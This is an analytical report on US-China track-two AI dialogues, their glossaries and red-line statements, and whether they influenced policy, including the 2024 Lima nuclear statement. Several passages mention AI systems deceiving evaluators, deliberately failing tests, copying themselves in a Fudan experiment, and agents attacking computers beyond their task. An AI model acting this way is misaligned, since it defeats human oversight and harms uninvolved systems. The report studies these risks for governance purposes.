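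The later terms also include "loss of control", which the American experts apply when humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system can deceive them or copy itself. Defining the term once did not settle its meaning, and the teams discussed it again in Dubai and Munich.

Nobody has shown that an official in either government used the glossary. The closest known case came in June 2026, when Xiao spoke at a United Nations consultation on military AI, in a session on "Foundational Terms and Concepts". But CISS did not mention the glossary when it described the talk. It said Xiao explained how China understands the terms, drawing on Chinese policy documents and official positions. Forrest has said the glossary helped produce the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons, a claim that the chapter on that statement examines.

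The glossary would be hard to trace in official texts even if officials had used it. Its American entries come largely from Pentagon documents, and several of the Chinese ones come from national standards and policy papers, so a matching phrase in a later government text could have come directly from those sources. The claim that the glossary influenced policy therefore gets a D. The glossary was more useful to the dialogue's participants, who now know which words to be careful with. The two teams do not share one set of definitions, although Forrest called it a "common glossary".

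### The military talks in Thailand

In May 2024, around the time American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks on AI, an unofficial group met in Thailand to discuss military AI. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He and another former official described the Thailand talks in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, which did not name the organiser.

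The group's agenda points to INHR, an organisation that runs dialogues and holds events at the United Nations in Geneva. When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They then moved on to testing, and planned to take up AI and biological and chemical weapons next. Publications match each of these stages:

- The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation in Geneva, released a draft code of conduct for AI-enabled military systems after two years of consultations among Chinese, American and other experts.
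- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarised a paper on testing in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) and directed readers to INHR for the full text.
- INHR (2025) presented recommendations on AI and biology in December 2025, with Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as co-sponsors.

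INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025) also dates INHR's dialogue to 2018, around the time DefenseScoop's sources say the AI talks began. INHR therefore probably convened the Thailand meeting, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue probably convened the earlier phase.

One of the group's exercises began with a "Blue-Land" weapon hitting a "Green-Land" aircraft and killing the pilot. Blue-Land's government insisted that an algorithm had made a mistake. The participants quickly realised that Green-Land would not believe this, and that Blue-Land could prove it only if it had done extensive work on safety and transparency beforehand. The former official thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese participants, who preferred to discuss broad principles, that they also had to discuss details.

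The details were sometimes contentious. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75%. The Americans asked whether he meant a 25% risk of an accident, and he replied, "One dead American?" The former official who told the story thought the Chinese official might have been joking.

The testing paper took nearly two years and also involved experts from India and Europe. Its 22 practices include testing under conditions as close as possible to real use, checking again for hazards before a system moves to a new environment, and paying special attention to the known weaknesses of large language models. Some of the practices are cautious. The former official had wanted standards for investigating accidents, so that each country could trust the other to find the cause and keep a faulty weapon out of service until it was fixed. The final wording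 is that governments and international agencies "should consider establishing" such standards, and nothing obliges a country to share an investigation's findings with its rival.

This group has described its contact with officials more openly than the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have. The American members met officials from the Pentagon's policy and technology offices before they went to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official assumed that someone on the Chinese side was collecting intelligence at every meeting. He didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get the American arguments to the Chinese government faster.

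The claim that the testing practices changed policy gets a D, because the Pentagon meetings show that the ideas could have reached American policy but not that anyone adopted them. An anonymous participant's larger claim gets a C. The participant said that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the November 2023 summit without Track 2 talks, because officials needed help with such a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders.

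Members of several dialogues make similar claims, but their accounts are not always independent, because some people take part in more than one dialogue. Zhang Ling, who has retired from China's National Defense University, has taken part in INHR's dialogue and travelled to Geneva with the CISS delegation in 2026. Xiao is a leading figure in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and also joined the digital economy dialogue in October 2025.

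### Joint recommendations on the digital economy

The digital economy dialogue produces a single text that both delegations accept. Sixteen Chinese and eight American participants met in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The group included more business people than the military dialogues usually do. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegation, and Xu Lin, chairman of the China-US Green Fund, led the Chinese one. The participants discussed chips, AI and wireless networks and wrote recommendations for both governments.

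The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) proposes that the two countries agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. It also proposes a high-level dialogue between leading AI laboratories and safety experts on loss of control of AI, and official AI safety talks focused on compatible testing methods. Such methods would let each country understand the other's test results without first agreeing on how safe a model has to be.

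They also ran into a translation problem. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security". When Americans talk about AI security, they tend to mean weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control, and *anquan* does not match that usage well.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, the day before the dialogue ended, and postponed several trade measures. The dialogue can't have caused that decision, since officials were already negotiating it while the experts were still drafting. No one has traced the dialogue's AI recommendations into a government decision, so it gets a D for influence. The text describes Track 2 conversations as often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" and recommends more of them. Its writers organise and attend such conversations, so their support is to be expected.

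### Dialogues that include serving officials

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's workshops cover fail-safe measures, the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They address AI as one of the technologies that could create weaknesses in nuclear systems. Grandview hosted the second workshop in Beijing on 11–14 October 2025, with support from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts.

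The organisers want every nuclear-armed state to review its own safeguards, as the United States did in 1990–92 and 2022–24. A government can do this without a treaty or inspections and does not have to share the results. This makes it an unusually easy request for an unofficial group to make of a secretive government, although outsiders may never learn whether the government agreed.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) describes talks between a visiting delegation of former officials and experts and a Chinese group that included serving officials. The organisers planned to raise the talks to Track 1.5 and reported that the Americans were invited to a 2026 arms control forum run by China's defence ministry. They also agreed to keep promoting a fail-safe review in China. The invitation is a sign of official interest, but it does not show that China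 decided to hold a review, so the claim of influence gets a D.

The Asia Society, a New York non-profit, calls its dialogue Track 1.5. Its Chinese partner, the International Department, manages the Communist Party's relations with foreign parties and political figures. About 40 people attended the third meeting, in Beijing on 25 August 2026. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) lists Chinese officials and Americans from "strategic and business circles" among them, but mentions no serving American officials. The Chinese government was therefore much more directly involved than the American government.

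The Americans probably attend mainly for access. The day before the dialogue, they met Wang Huning, one of the most senior Chinese leaders. Liu Haixing, the head of the International Department, spoke at the dialogue itself. The agenda covered AI, trade and political trust. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) reports that Chinese state television credited the earlier meetings with "a range of concrete proposals", but it does not name any. This dialogue also gets a D for its influence on AI policy.

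### What participants think the talks can and cannot do

Most participants who speak on the record claim only modest results. Scott Kennedy, for example, says unofficial talks prepare the ground but cannot replace leadership. He told NPR that they provide "a sort of road map" of each side's views and how it would probably react in different scenarios. Shanahan has noticed that Chinese participants now admit China is behind in some areas of AI but consider the subject too important not to discuss.

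A road map by private experts may be wrong. When a journalist asked in January 2025 how the two armed forces differed in their use of AI, Schneider said that nobody in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published its policies on military AI but the Americans were still waiting for similar documents from China. American participants therefore have less to check Chinese statements against than their Chinese counterparts, who can compare much of what Americans tell them with Pentagon documents.

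The talks also depend on the state of US-China relations, which they are meant to improve. Xiao believes that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but says that political tension limited its progress and new sanctions made meetings harder. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter partly because they show that China's leaders have given a "green light" to engage on the subject.

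Candour can also be risky. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that participants could reveal AI capabilities that their governments want to keep secret. The people who know most about advanced systems are the most useful in a technical discussion, but they could also reveal the most.

The first official AI talks, in May 2024, tested how far unofficial preparation can help. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times by then, and Brookings saw "considerable opportunity" for the official and unofficial talks to inform one another. Hass, who takes part in the unofficial dialogue, later called the official meeting "shambolic". The two delegations had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and goals. He blamed a lack of diplomatic groundwork, which the two governments had to do themselves.

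## What have meetings of scientists and AI companies produced?

Computer scientists and AI companies from North America and China have also met unofficially. They know things that diplomats usually don't, such as how an advanced model behaves when engineers try to make it fail.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang founded a Tsinghua institute for AI research. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the group had met five times by 2026.

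The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now works with partner institutions to organise the meetings. The Berggruen Institute, one of the funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, provided the venue in Venice. Participants there produced the statement described in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The format draws heavily on the Pugwash conferences, in that a small group of eminent scientists talks in private and then issues a public text. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

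| Meeting | Date | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | October 2023 | Independent audits, monitoring of large data centres, and red lines that trigger a shutdown |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice | September 2024 | Plans for AI emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, verifiable red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design |
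| London | April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

At Ditchley the scientists wanted governments to be able to terminate a dangerous system "including all copies", as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records. They did not list the behaviour that should trigger this. The Beijing group did so five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Under its red lines, no AI system should:

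- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

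The rule on deception helps regulators enforce the other four. A regulator has to test a model to find out whether it can copy itself, and the test is worthless if the model can recognise it and deliberately fail.

In Venice the scientists proposed that developers be required to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines, and that countries be able to refuse market access to those that did not comply. The London group warned that people with limited technical skills might within a year master some of the cyberattack methods that only states now have, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This is probably an easier subject for Washington and Beijing, since neither gains when criminals acquire such methods and neither has to restrain its own companies for the other's benefit.

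The scientists had access to officials, at least in China. On the second day in Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement from FAR.AI, a research group that helped with the meeting. Three months later Xi Jinping wrote to Yao, praising his work as a scientist and teacher. The claim that the proposal impressed the officials gets a C, because they could easily have been polite to prizewinning scientists without being impressed, and Xi's letter is evidence of Yao's standing rather than of agreement with his views on red lines.

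### Where did the red line on self-replication go?

The idea of self-replication is worth tracing because it is specific and because it matters in practice. If a system can copy itself to other computers, switching off the original no longer stops it.

Western governments and AI companies were already addressing autonomous replication before the scientists met in Beijing. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that outside evaluators had tested whether its GPT-4 model could replicate on its own. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from American AI companies that covered models' ability to copy themselves, and the G7 countries put similar wording in a code of conduct that October. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, also dealt with autonomous replication. The Beijing group therefore cannot have introduced the idea to Western governments or companies, but it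 went further than these texts, which treated replication as a risk to examine, by saying that no system should be able to do it.

The closest match in a later government text comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where ministers from more than two dozen countries warned of "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". "Replication and adaptation" was already a standard term among the evaluators who tested models for this ability. The rest closely resembles the Beijing condition about "explicit human approval", which was then ten weeks old. Bengio could have brought this wording from one text to the other, since he had signed the Beijing statement and chaired the international scientific report prepared for the summit.

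That is better evidence than most claims of influence have, but it still gets a D because two groups of drafters could easily have come up with "explicit human approval" separately. The ministers' drafts would be needed to show whether they did. Even a proven link would show influence mainly on Western governments and their partners, because China took part in the summit but did not endorse the ministers' statement.

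TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, published an AI safety framework in September 2024. Its list of future risks included systems that acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and seek power. The Beijing statement also lists replication and power-seeking, and the scientists had presented that list to Chinese officials six months earlier. But the same dangers appear together in much of the English-language research on AI safety, which the drafters could have read, so the claim that the Beijing statement shaped the framework also gets a D.

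A broader version of the claim is that international meetings made AI safety a respectable subject in Chinese policy without supplying any wording. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues this in its history of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It cites the participation of leading Chinese figures in the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and in a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. It also traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s, well before IDAIS. By July 2026 Xi was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The explanation is plausible, but rates no higher than a C without confirmation from a Chinese official. Xi had other reasons to worry about control by 2026,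 including the behaviour of AI systems.

The red line also spread among researchers and campaigners. World Economic Forum (2025) mentioned the Beijing statement when it discussed bans on unauthorised self-replication. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026 and suggested replication as a possible red line, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. The call is not a UN document. One of its organisers was the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, so the idea was passing between overlapping groups of experts.

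Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could already copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, published in December 2024, Pan and colleagues connected two openly available models to software tools and told them to replicate themselves. A system based on Meta's Llama model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and one based on Alibaba's Qwen did so in 90%. Read literally, the rule that "no AI system should be able to copy itself" had been broken within nine months. A defender of the rule could reply that the models had human approval, because the researchers had asked for the copies. A government that wanted to adopt the rule would first have to decide whether it banned the ability to self-copy or only unapproved use of that ability, and how hard the copying had to be to count. Participants at the Shanghai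 meeting in July 2025, which IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes as a discussion of misalignment, called for specific, verifiable red lines.

### Overlap on paper

In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy papers and corporate documents in their original languages. They adapted the categories of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, to record which risks each text mentioned and which ways of governing AI it favoured. They found strong or moderate overlap between the two countries' documents on several points, including worries about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for involving many kinds of organisation in governance.

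*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an essay from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, focuses on extreme dangers. A framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, requires developers to test models for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The essay finds the same approach in TC260's standards, the rules of the Emirati company G42 and the EU's AI Act, and interprets this as a shared instinct that somebody should test for four specific dangers before a model reaches the public.

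Comparisons like these help in choosing a subject for talks, because a topic that both sides already write about is less likely to end a meeting. They are much weaker evidence of influence. American and Chinese officials read many of the same research papers and follow the same incidents, so their documents would overlap even if the two countries' experts had never met. Shared general concerns are the weakest evidence. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a dialogue influenced a Chinese text, and the text turns out to mention transparency. If such a mention is 95% likely with influence and 90% likely without it, the chance rises only to about 26%. An unusual phrase that is three times as likely with influence would raise it from 25% to 50%.

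Overlap between documents can also hide disagreement. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries defined "autonomous weapon" differently, but a researcher who checked only whether each document mentioned such weapons would have counted the two sides as agreeing. The choice of documents matters too, because a Shanghai laboratory's framework may be a much better guide to what Chinese scientists want than to what the Chinese government would sign. The experts' statements are not fully independent of one another either, since Bengio, Russell and Zhang also helped to write the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities.

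### The Geneva meetings of 2023

The scientists in IDAIS publish what they agree on, but another set of meetings stayed secret until the Financial Times disclosed them in January 2024. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024) recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to Geneva in July and October 2023 to meet experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation better known for its work on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings.

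Chinese technology companies such as Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance did not attend, according to the Financial Times. Google DeepMind did not attend either, but it received a briefing. The American and Canadian companies were therefore talking to academics rather than to their Chinese competitors. This reduced the risk of leaking trade secrets but also meant that nobody on the Chinese side could commit a laboratory to anything.

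Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* repeats the newspaper's report that, according to a negotiator, American, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings. This does not mean that the governments sponsored them, and the companies did not speak for Washington. Participants discussed misinformation and its threat to social cohesion, possible technical cooperation, and policy proposals. One participant argued that no international standard for AI safety was possible without these particular countries and companies. DailyAI quotes the participant as saying that if they agreed, it would be "much easier to bring the others along".

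The participants said that their proposals fed into the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, and into the Bletchley summit that November. This claim gets a C. The proposals had little time to influence the Security Council, which met on 18 July, within weeks at most of the first Geneva session. At Bletchley, China joined the United States and others in a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, but Britain had announced in September, before the October meeting, that it would invite China. The Geneva group could still have influenced what the delegates said, and publishing its proposals would allow a comparison with the declaration.

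The group also planned further discussions on how to make AI systems respect each society's laws and values. The results of those discussions are unknown, so the claim that Geneva led to lasting cooperation gets a D.

### The companies' call for a slowdown

In a public statement on 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

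Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and pointed to a recent incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can verify its safety practices.
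2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step had several levels, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported a slowdown.

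In the same essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Within two days, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what safety cooperation would look like from Beijing's side if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

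Chinese state media also attacked the companies' motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, and that the company was buying huge amounts of computing power. A Beijing analyst told the newspaper that the leading firms wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Global Times has its own reasons to make this argument, but it also quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who called the proposal an attempt at regulatory capture.

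The companies also lacked their own government's support. President Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that attempts to coordinate AI development were a "globalist" plot. Altman and Amodei called for international cooperation at the Security Council the next day anyway, as 杨 reported in *OpenAI与Anthropic联袂呼吁AI放缓与国际协调，与特朗普立场分歧*.

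The two governments thus rejected a slowdown for opposite reasons. Trump expected it to help China catch up, while Chinese commentators expected it to keep China behind. Either could be right, depending on the terms. A limit on only the most advanced models would give a follower time to close the gap, while a limit on everyone's rate of improvement, combined with chip controls, would keep the follower behind. Amodei evidently preferred the second kind, since he wrote that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". The missile treaties are therefore an awkward comparison, because each superpower accepted limits that left it able to deter the other, whereas China would be accepting a limit while it was behind.

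*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts doubted the two presidents would agree to a slowdown when they met on 24 September. The results the presidents announced were the incident channel and the dialogue, which they had already agreed on in May. The claim that the companies' call influenced the summit therefore gets a D.

The reaction partly shows that companies make bad messengers, since these companies were themselves parties to the dispute. The week before the essay, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic had also argued in an earlier paper that a shortage of computing power held Chinese laboratories back, and had praised export controls for defending the American lead, so Chinese officials would not have seen it as neutral.

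But a better messenger would not have overcome every objection. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong around the beginning of December 2026, saying "Development is paramount", according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would presumably have given a neutral intermediary the same answer. Yet he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to what Chinese and Western scientists had asked for in Beijing in 2024. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to "powerful figures with vested interests" setting the pace, in Kanchwala's paraphrase, but wanted mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Who proposes narrow measures like these could matter a good deal.

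The proposal was harder to accept because it was public. Amodei had to use the same essay to convince Washington that a slowdown would not end its lead and to convince Beijing that it was not a trap. In Geneva in 2023, the companies had been able to talk to Chinese experts out of public view. A mediator could have asked the Chinese side privately which limits it might accept, and left chip controls to the governments.

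## Did unofficial talks produce the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the Thailand talks, has since credited years of unofficial dialogue with making the agreement possible. If he is right, it is the most important achievement of unofficial AI diplomacy so far.

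### What the two governments announced

The presidents signed nothing in Lima, and each government published its own account of the meeting. According to the White House, the presidents "affirmed" that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

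China's foreign ministry published two accounts on 17 November. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), contained the nuclear sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but nothing on military AI. About three and a half hours later, a spokesperson released a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which used "affirmed" and added a sentence on military AI that closely matched the American one. By midday, the two governments had published almost the same wording.

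The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, and only its place in a paragraph about AI shows that it concerns AI. Neither government defined "control" or offered a way to check the other's compliance. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He described the statement as a basic principle to build on, and acknowledged that he had no assurance the Trump administration would do so.

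### The case for the unofficial talks

Shanahan told NPR in September 2026 that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". In May 2024, before the agreement, he named AI in nuclear command and control as one of the topics on which unofficial talks should inform official ones, according to DefenseScoop.

Brookings has better evidence, because some of it dates from before Lima. In early 2024 it published the points of agreement from its dialogue with Tsinghua University, and these included human control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios, recalled in the Brookings discussion of January 2025 that one of the first sets included AI and nuclear use, and that she had wondered whether the group was ready for it. Lu Chuanying, on the Chinese side, remembered almost everyone insisting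 on keeping a human in the loop.

At the same event Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, said he and his colleagues were "proud to say" that the two presidents had endorsed the principle. He did not say that the presidents got it from the dialogue. Kahl had run the Pentagon's policy office until mid-2023, so he would have been well placed to know if the American side had taken the principle from the dialogue.

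Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped to fund the dialogue, went further and said the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the teams published their glossaries in August 2024, when the two governments had already been negotiating for months. The first six terms they discussed covered subjects such as unmanned systems, lethality and human-machine interaction, but not nuclear command. Drafts could have helped earlier, but the claim gets no more than a C.

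In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, published its final report. In the part titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission said it thought China was becoming interested in official talks on military AI, and cited in a footnote the active part that Chinese experts had taken in several Track 2 dialogues. It wanted Washington to encourage that interest. The footnote shows that unofficial talks influenced advice to the US government about whether China would talk, more than three years before the Lima agreement. Whether Biden's officials drew the same conclusion from those dialogues is unknown.

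### The principle before Lima

The commission also recommended the principle itself. Arranged by date, the known steps towards the Lima statement are mostly official and mostly American:

- 2020: Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association organised a consultation with the commission, at which the association argued for human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association (2023).
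- March 2021: The commission advised the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.
- 29 July 2022: The three Western nuclear powers promised to keep human control over actions critical to their nuclear decisions, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022).
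- October 2022: The Pentagon made almost the same promise in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), its statement of nuclear policy.
- February 2023: The State Department included the three-power promise in a draft declaration on military AI. By November it had removed the passage so that other countries would find the declaration easier to endorse, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).
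- 2 June 2023: Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, suggested a "human-in-the-loop" commitment among the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, which include China.
- 11 November 2023: The South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. At Woodside four days later, they agreed only that their experts would discuss the risks of AI.
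- Early 2024: Brookings published the understanding that its dialogue had reached.
- 2 May 2024: Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments, according to The Japan Times (2024).
- September 2024: China declined to endorse a text from a summit on military AI in Seoul that called for human control of nuclear weapons, as reported in Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).
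- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima.

The United States had therefore committed itself publicly more than two years before Lima, and the three Western powers did not need Chinese scholars to give them the idea. They described the commitment at the time as "consistent with long-standing policy". In 2021 the commission had also described it as existing American policy, citing a Pentagon handbook under which only the president can authorise nuclear use. Britain's defence ministry had promised in June 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI.

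Private experts may still have influenced American policy from within the United States. The Arms Control Association says that the commission adopted its recommendations and that the commission's report then influenced the Nuclear Posture Review. The next review did contain the affirmation the commission had asked for. But the association is the only source for its own part in this, so its claim gets a C. It was also an American group advising an American commission, which is ordinary lobbying rather than mediation between countries.

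The people in the official and unofficial efforts knew one another. Sullivan made his June 2023 proposal at the association's annual meeting. The programme for that day also listed a panel on AI in nuclear command with Chris Meserole, one of the founders of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and Paul Dean, who appealed to China eleven months later. Meserole could easily have told Dean what Chinese experts thought of the principle. The unofficial talks could not have influenced the agreement without some contact of this kind, but the contact does not show that they did.

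### Why did China agree?

The unofficial talks were most likely to have mattered in Beijing, because only China's public position changed. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that little changed even there. Each government, they write, had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and neither made its policy conditional on the other's. They conclude that the negotiation was about "the timing and context of the announcement". Brookings published their article even though it helps run the dialogue whose importance they play down.

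They are clearly right about the United States. Their claim about China is a reasonable inference. Chinese leaders have always kept tight personal control of nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see why they would give it up to software. Joe Wang, a former official on the National Security Council staff, told Breaking Defense before the Woodside summit that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". But the 2021 commission had found it unclear whether China and Russia shared American concerns, and China had published much less about its nuclear command.

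A government can also hold a policy and refuse to announce it. Sullivan (2026), who oversaw the American effort, explained China's reluctance in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He wrote that Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. After Lima, a Reuters article carried by ThePrint reported that Washington had spent months pushing against China's long resistance to nuclear arms talks. China had suspended the official arms control talks that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

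Sullivan has said that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, but he told PBS in February 2026 that it took "nearly a year". The negotiation would have begun before Woodside on the first figure, which fits the newspaper report of a planned pledge, and just after it on the second. Either way, officials from the two countries spent about a year on this one commitment, roughly as long as a modest treaty takes to negotiate.

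Unofficial talks could have reduced the distrust that Sullivan describes. A Chinese official who receives an American proposal on nuclear weapons will wonder what advantage Washington expects from it. But a Tsinghua scholar who has discussed the subject with the same Americans for five years can report that they really do worry about accidents and that their government has made the same promise to everyone else. This is the most plausible way the dialogues might have helped, although it would have done nothing about Russia.

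Sullivan does not credit the unofficial talks with producing the Lima agreement. In his 2026 essay, he calls them valuable and says they should continue, but writes that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". The usual reasons for officials to keep quiet about an unofficial channel were weaker for Sullivan, who had left office and was praising such channels in the same essay. His omission is therefore evidence against Shanahan's claim, but only weak evidence, because a former national security adviser may remember his own team's diplomacy better than other people's.

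The Chinese side has provided even less. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing had come to accept in November what it had refused in September, Sullivan said he could not speak for its decision-making. The foreign ministry's two accounts of the meeting do not explain the change. When Xiao Qian of Tsinghua was asked in January 2025 how the dialogue had performed, she listed its work on identifying risks, its partial consensus on military AI and its glossary, but did not mention Lima. She thought scholars should "get ready for the future" while the governments were not prepared to discuss the subject directly. An official in Beijing who had read the scholars' reports could settle much of this question, but none has spoken about them in public.

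### Substance, timing and wording

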